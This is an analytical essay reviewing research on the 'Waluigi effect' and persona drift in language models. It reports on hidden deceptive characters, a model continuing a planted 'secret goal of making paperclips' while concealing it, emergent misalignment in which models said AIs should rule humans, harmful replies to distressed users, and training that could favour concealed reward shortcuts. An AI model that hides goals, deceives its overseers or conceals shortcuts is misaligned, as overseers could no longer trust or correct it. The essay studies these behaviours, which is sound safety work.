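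The axis affects behaviour as well as tracking it. When Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from falling below a typical Assistant value, prompts that assign a harmful persona produced nearly 60% fewer harmful replies, with no loss on tests of ability. The axis also seems to exist before most of the post-training, since pushing base models along it made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

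To watch the character change, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away, without any jailbreak attempt. The simulated users caused this by demanding that the model reflect on its own workings, asking what its experience was like, requesting a particular literary voice or disclosing emotional distress.

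The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. This would be surprising if models fell into characters and stayed there. But the user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation, so the result doesn't rule out some lasting effect from earlier turns.

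In one case the Assistant character did come back. Prompted to act as a broker of inside information, Qwen gave unethical advice over several turns. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's position gradually returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one, for help with a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

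Other conversations did not recover. Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening a conscious AI, even as the user mentioned worried relatives. Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These are serious failures, but the users kept pressing in the same direction throughout, so the conversations don't show whether the character would have returned if the subject had changed.

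A character can also be low on the axis without being a waluigi. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful replies. Pushing a model to the far end often produced mystical or theatrical prose rather than an assistant with its values reversed. Because Lu and colleagues built the axis from characters played openly, nobody knows where a character that imitates the Assistant would fall on it.

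Much longer sessions can produce drift even in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and found drift in models from several organisations. Some drifted almost at once, while one hardly moved. The models were continuing transcripts that other models had written, so the test doesn't show how far each would drift on its own. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual assistant manner in all 23. Manner is only part of character, but a change that so little text can undo is hard to describe as absorbing.

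A character can also drift towards the Assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models gradually lost their assigned persona, in some cases within eight rounds, and in others eventually returned to their default behaviour. A common explanation is that the opening instructions receive less attention as the conversation grows. A chatbot told to hate croissants might therefore end up with no strong opinion of them, whereas Nardo's argument predicts that it would secretly love them.

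An old character can still affect a model's behavior after a deliberate switch to a new one. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), models that handle both text and images usually adopted a new personality mid-conversation, but expressed it more weakly than in a fresh conversation. On a five-point questionnaire, an instruction to be closed to new experience lowered the openness score to 1.0 in a fresh conversation but only to 2.3 after a switch. This weaker effect is what one would expect if earlier lines still counted as evidence for the old personality.

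### A secret goal supplied by half a sentence

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example that comes much closer to a concealed character. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and started its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned that nobody could detect the goal as long as it kept to general remarks, and gave the user a friendly, unremarkable answer about trying to be helpful.

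Making paperclips is a stock example of an AI's goal in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it is extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. They think the model was portraying the speaker as an AI and filled in a secret that such a character might plausibly have.

A sincere Assistant could have written the visible answer, which is what Nardo would expect from a waluigi. But the planted words had already established that a secret goal existed, and the model only had to name it. The example therefore shows that a model can supply a deceptive character on request. It doesn't show how much weight that character had beforehand or, since the published exchange stops after one answer, whether the character would have lasted.

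### Where conversations between copies end

Conversations between two copies of a model can test whether long conversations usually produce a waluigi, because no user is there to steer them. Anthropic ran such conversations for the system card, or safety report, that it released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them little instruction beyond telling them they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages representing silence.

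Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The behavior also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role, including harmful ones. In one of these tests, the model began by planning a covert network with darknet servers and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended by writing Buddhist-sounding verse. Anthropic had seen no other comparable state. But when the copies could end the conversation, they usually did after about seven turns, before the spiritual material began.

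Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the bliss state as the result of a small bias that accumulates. In this account, training Claude to be kind, open-minded and curious produced a character who is "kind of a hippie", and two such characters talking to each other strengthen that tendency with every turn. The mixture formula implies something similar. With exact updating, an ending that most conversations reach must belong to characters that held most of the weight at the start. The ordinary Assistant would then reach bliss by talking to a copy of itself, without any change of character.

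Conversations between copies of later models ended differently. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the bliss state accounted for 32% of endings with Claude Opus 4.1 and disappeared from version 4.5 onwards. Conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank to single emoji 66% of the time, and those between copies of Mythos Preview most often ended in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to finish. The system card describes something similar when Anthropic had a user reply only "hi" again and again. The model invented stories that it built up over 50 to 100 turns, and its replies eventually shrank to an emoji or "hi".

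Other companies' models have characteristic endings too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Different models' debates started out similar but diverged, and each model's final replies formed their own cluster. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. When different models debated each other, each tended to move towards its partner's usual ending. Claude Haiku had a strong influence on its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

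Nardo was right that long conversations can settle into stable states. The known examples vary with the model and the company's training, and none is the Assistant's opposite. They come from copies of a model chatting or debating with each other, where nobody is trying to draw out a villain. They are therefore evidence against the claim that conversations end with the waluigi by default, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a determined user could bring about that ending.

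## Whether training a good character strengthens its opposite

Nardo also argued that RLHF, a post-training method meant to remove bad behaviour, keeps the deceptive waluigis and probably makes the danger worse. This dispute is separate from the one about collapse, because the cap on collapse could hold in every conversation even if training had raised the waluigis' starting weight and therefore the cap itself.

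### What a reward cannot tell apart

In RLHF, the reward depends only on the reply, so a waluigi who behaves well because people are watching writes the same replies as a luigi and earns the same reward. If training removed every character who misbehaves in front of the raters and kept the others in the same proportions, these waluigis would remain alongside the luigis.

| Character | Share before training | Share after training |
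|---|---|---|
| Sincerely good | 18% | 90% |
| Bad, but well behaved during training | 2% | 10% |
| Openly bad | 30% | 0% |
| All others | 50% | 0% |

Nardo is right in the sense that the pretenders' share has grown fivefold. But the luigis' share has grown fivefold too, and the bad characters' total share has fallen from 32% to 10%. One commenter on Nardo's post made a similar point, that selecting for helpfulness mainly produces helpfulness, but whatever harm is left will come from something that used to look harmless. That is a reason to worry about the remaining cases, but it doesn't show that the opposite character has become easier to elicit.

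The commenter cfoster0 objected that training doesn't strengthen a character that is never expressed during training. In the mixture formula, a character that hates the user but perfectly imitates politeness contributes to every polite reply, so it is rewarded too. But training a network adjusts the computations that produced the reply, and hatred that never affected a word wasn't one of them. The better description depends on whether the hostile character exists in the network separately from the politeness, which can't be determined from the formula.

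Nardo's empirical evidence came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which found that RLHF made models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. These were real side effects of training at the time, but they fit the theory poorly, because a waluigi that behaves well under observation has no reason to reveal in a questionnaire that it fears being shut down.

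Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, expected that the effect either wasn't real or would mostly disappear with better data. In early 2023 a model had few conversations with helpful AI assistants to learn from, so it had to guess how one behaves from fiction and human talk. Kulveit proposed training on examples of an assistant who never turns into a waluigi and who recovers from small lapses. The model would then learn that assistants are a separate kind of character and that the usual plot twists don't apply to them. In the table's terms, this would raise the share of sincerely good characters relative to the pretenders. Kulveit added that it was annoying that Sydney's transcripts were already in the training data.

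*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* makes the narrower objection that training for a desirable trait won't make its opposite easier to elicit if the trait is simple and the training data already contains both. For example, a base model can already write rude characters, so training it to be polite wouldn't teach it what rudeness is.

### A theorem about offsetting weights

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, gave Nardo's claim a mathematical form. They too treat a model as a combination of characters, but they multiply the characters' probabilities where Nardo adds them:

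P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is an outcome, such as the next token, and the weights β add up to 1. This amounts to averaging logits instead of probabilities. Each weight is the strength of a character's influence on every word, not the probability that the character is speaking, so the martingale argument about collapse doesn't apply to it. Lee and colleagues wanted combinations in which every member does better, by its own standards, than it would alone. They prove that adding probabilities can never achieve this, while multiplying them sometimes can.

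The theorem applies when training raises luigi's weight but is allowed to change the model's overall behaviour only slightly. Raising luigi's weight shifts the model's probabilities in luigi's direction, so other weights must change to offset the shift. Either a character opposed to luigi gains weight, or a character who leans the same way as luigi loses some.

An invented example has three characters. Luigi is polite 80% of the time, waluigi 20%, and a neutral character 50%.

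| Luigi's weight | Waluigi's weight | Neutral weight | Chance of a polite reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 53.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 56.9% |

If luigi's weight must rise to 0.3 while the model stays exactly as polite as before, waluigi's weight must also rise to 0.3. But waluigi's weight can stay the same or fall if the model may become more polite.

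Lee and colleagues highlight the case of a single opposed character, but no set of weights can meet the conditions they set for it. They assume that none of the "aligned" characters, which they define to include neutral ones, loses weight. They conclude that waluigi's weight must increase if the permitted change in behaviour is small enough. But the theorem also requires the changes in weight to sum to zero, so if luigi gains weight and only waluigi is allowed to lose it, waluigi must lose at least as much as luigi gains. The general inequality still holds because it allows a neutral character to lose weight instead, as in the second row of the table.

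Even the general result assumes that luigi's gain is fixed in advance and that the model can change only a little. Developers do often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, and Lee and colleagues show that a tight limit of that kind is roughly equivalent to theirs. But training under such a penalty could raise luigi by less than the theorem assumes. Training is also meant to change the model's behaviour, and the theorem restricts how much that behaviour can change.

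Lee and colleagues also propose bringing out the waluigi on purpose and then suppressing it, which they call "Waluigi shattering". In a second theorem, they prove that this can reduce the probability of a harmful outcome more than reinforcing luigi alone, for the same small change to the model. This is because each character adds a direction in which training can move the probabilities, and an extra direction lets training target the harmful outcome more precisely. The proof requires only that the new direction be independent of the old ones and correlated with the harmful outcome, positively or negatively, so a newly introduced good character could work just as well. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to teach the model the villain in the first place.

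Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline. They don't claim to have identified a waluigi in any real model, and they say their components need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a character.

### What training on bad behaviour does

Experiments starting with *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley and colleagues (2025) have shown that a little training can change a model's whole character. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should rule over humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

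Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of person would write such code. Suppose a malicious programmer inserts an unrequested flaw half the time and an honest one does so once in a hundred programs. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. The same reasoning covers a stranger case they cite, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, apparently because the names implied a nineteenth-century speaker.

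Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, looked for the change inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into separate features that are often interpretable. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other they found. Turning it up increased the bad behaviour, and turning it down reduced it. The feature also activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. This is good evidence that the training strengthened a character the model already knew.

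These experiments do not show the Waluigi effect, because they brought out a bad character by training on bad acts, whereas Nardo predicted that training on good acts would bring one out. OpenAI found that training on wrong answers in any of many narrow subjects caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. It also used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of its o3-mini model for incorrect information or vulnerable code. The version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became more misaligned than the one that had. If learning to refuse had made the opposite character easier to reach, the version that had learned to refuse should have become misaligned more readily.

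### Good behaviour with something left underneath

Treating bad behaviour as evidence about a character suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. An honest programmer and a malicious one are both likely to write insecure code if a user requests it, so the example hardly changes the odds that the character is malicious. Marks and colleagues report that the same insecure code no longer caused broad misalignment when the training prompts explicitly asked for it.

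*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) demonstrates the method on harmless traits. Its authors trained models on replies written in capitalised Spanish. Depending on the training prompt, the model later wrote either capitalised English or Spanish in ordinary letters, though every training reply had both traits. They suggest that a model learns only what it could not already predict, so if the training prompt specifies Spanish, the model learns only the capitals.

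However, some or all of the measured benefit may come from differences between the training and test prompts. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* points out that a model can learn to tie any behaviour to a fixed pattern in its training prompts. The behaviour then disappears in testing because the pattern is missing. This mechanism suppresses good traits as readily as bad ones.

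Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, has described results that illustrate this worry. According to Qureshi's notes on an interview with Evans, he tried diluting the bad data with good data, correcting the model with further training, and giving it innocent explanations for the bad behaviour. Each made the model look almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which the model had learned it. In one case, a model trained on a mix of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes behaved well in general but still turned bad in a certain setting.

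Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a waluigi, a character who passes ordinary inspection and changes on cue. It supports Nardo's suspicion that good behaviour in training can leave a bad character in place. But the experimenters had put the bad character there themselves, so the results aren't evidence that good training creates one.

Training could also encourage concealment even if the model has no hidden opposite character. Suppose developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and also penalise written reasoning that admits to them. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer. Nardo's point about rewards applies here, since training that scores what a model writes can favour concealment over honesty. But shortcuts can increase the reward for a model of any character, so a rise in unmentioned shortcuts would not be a sign of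 a waluigi.

### What training on good behaviour does

A commenter on Nardo's post suggested testing whether models behave more like waluigis after RLHF than before it. Another reader thought that ChatGPT's training had made it more resistant to hostile prompts, and warned that a more capable model may follow strange prompts better, which could look like a Waluigi effect. A fair test therefore has to compare models of similar ability.

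OpenAI came close to this in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote training conversations around fifteen good traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, set in twelve fields from health to law. They trained one model on a mixture in which these conversations made up 5%, and gave a second model the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

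The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered areas such as deception, cheating on tasks and harmful conduct. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant. In another version, the extra conversations were only about health, but the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health. Good traits therefore seem to spread much as bad ones do.

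Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to make the models behave badly. The model with the extra training was harder to steer towards harm with prompts, and it kept more of its good behaviour after further training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. BestHub's *What Drives AI Model Evolution?*, a summary of the study, gives figures for a prompt that assigned a harmful medical role. The ordinary model's alignment score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with extra training fell from 0.455 to 0.336. With a role meant to produce harmful mental-health answers, the ordinary model's score fell by 0.211 and the other model's by 0.032.

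Nardo's claim predicts that more training in good traits should make a model easier to turn bad, so the added resistance is the best evidence against the general claim. But the ordinary model had also been through extensive training, so the study measures the effect of adding more good examples, not of post-training as a whole. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they have not isolated the causes of the resistance. A waluigi that appears only after a rare trigger phrase would also go unnoticed unless someone happened to use the phrase.

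A sharper test would measure how many examples it takes to bring out the exact opposite of a trait, before and after training a model for that trait. The method that Bigelow and colleagues used for personas would suit this well. Nardo predicts that the number will fall after training.

The characters in a model's pre-training text also matter. Tice and colleagues (2026) varied how often AIs behaved well or badly in that text. Marks and colleagues report that more descriptions of bad AIs made the resulting assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of good ones made it behave better. This supports Kulveit's expectation about the value of steady examples. It also counts against a simple version of the waluigi argument, in which every description of a good AI makes a bad one more likely because it supplies most of what a model needs to produce one.

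### One refined character

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model of post-training keeps much of the simulator picture. In this account, post-training refines one of the base model's many characters, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. This extends the idea of characters to systems that have been through RLHF, where Shanahan and colleagues had doubted that it still applied. A direction similar to the Assistant Axis is already present in base models, which supports the account.

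Marks and colleagues agree with Nardo that a model can infer from good behaviour that a character is pretending. Their main example is an assistant trained to say that it has no emotions. If the assistant is otherwise warm and personable, a reader might well conclude that it has feelings and is hiding them. They predict that a language model would draw the same conclusion and might then portray the Assistant as dishonest in general. Training an assistant to stay eager when users abuse it could likewise suggest that the assistant is frustrated and lying about it.

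A smaller case is the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions at the start of a chat. An assistant could keep these secret by denying that they exist or by saying that it can't disclose them. Marks and colleagues recommend saying that it can't disclose them, because only a character willing to lie would deny that they exist.

These are predictions, and Marks and colleagues offer no experiment that tests the one about emotions. The predictions are also much narrower than Nardo's claim. Nardo expects a pretender behind any desirable trait, because the pretender would write the same lines, while Marks and colleagues expect one when the lines are hard to believe from a sincere speaker. They think developers can make this less likely by choosing replies that an honest character would give and by adding good AI role models to the training text.

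They leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. At one extreme, the network could be an alien agent with its own goals that only plays the Assistant. This view is often drawn as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster, behind a mask. At the other extreme, the network could resemble an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Between these, post-training might build a simple "router" that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play someone who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system misleads the user although no character is lying.

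One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that was about to report a coin toss. Heads would lead to a harmless probability problem, and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The difference could be because the network has preferences of its own, or because the Assistant's traits leak into other characters.

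Marks and colleagues also consider a possibility close to Nardo's breakfast dictatorship. The model might be simulating a whole story in which a sincerely helpful assistant is later corrupted, or is a sleeper agent without knowing it. The Assistant would then have nothing to hide, so examining its beliefs and intentions would not reveal that its behavior would later change.
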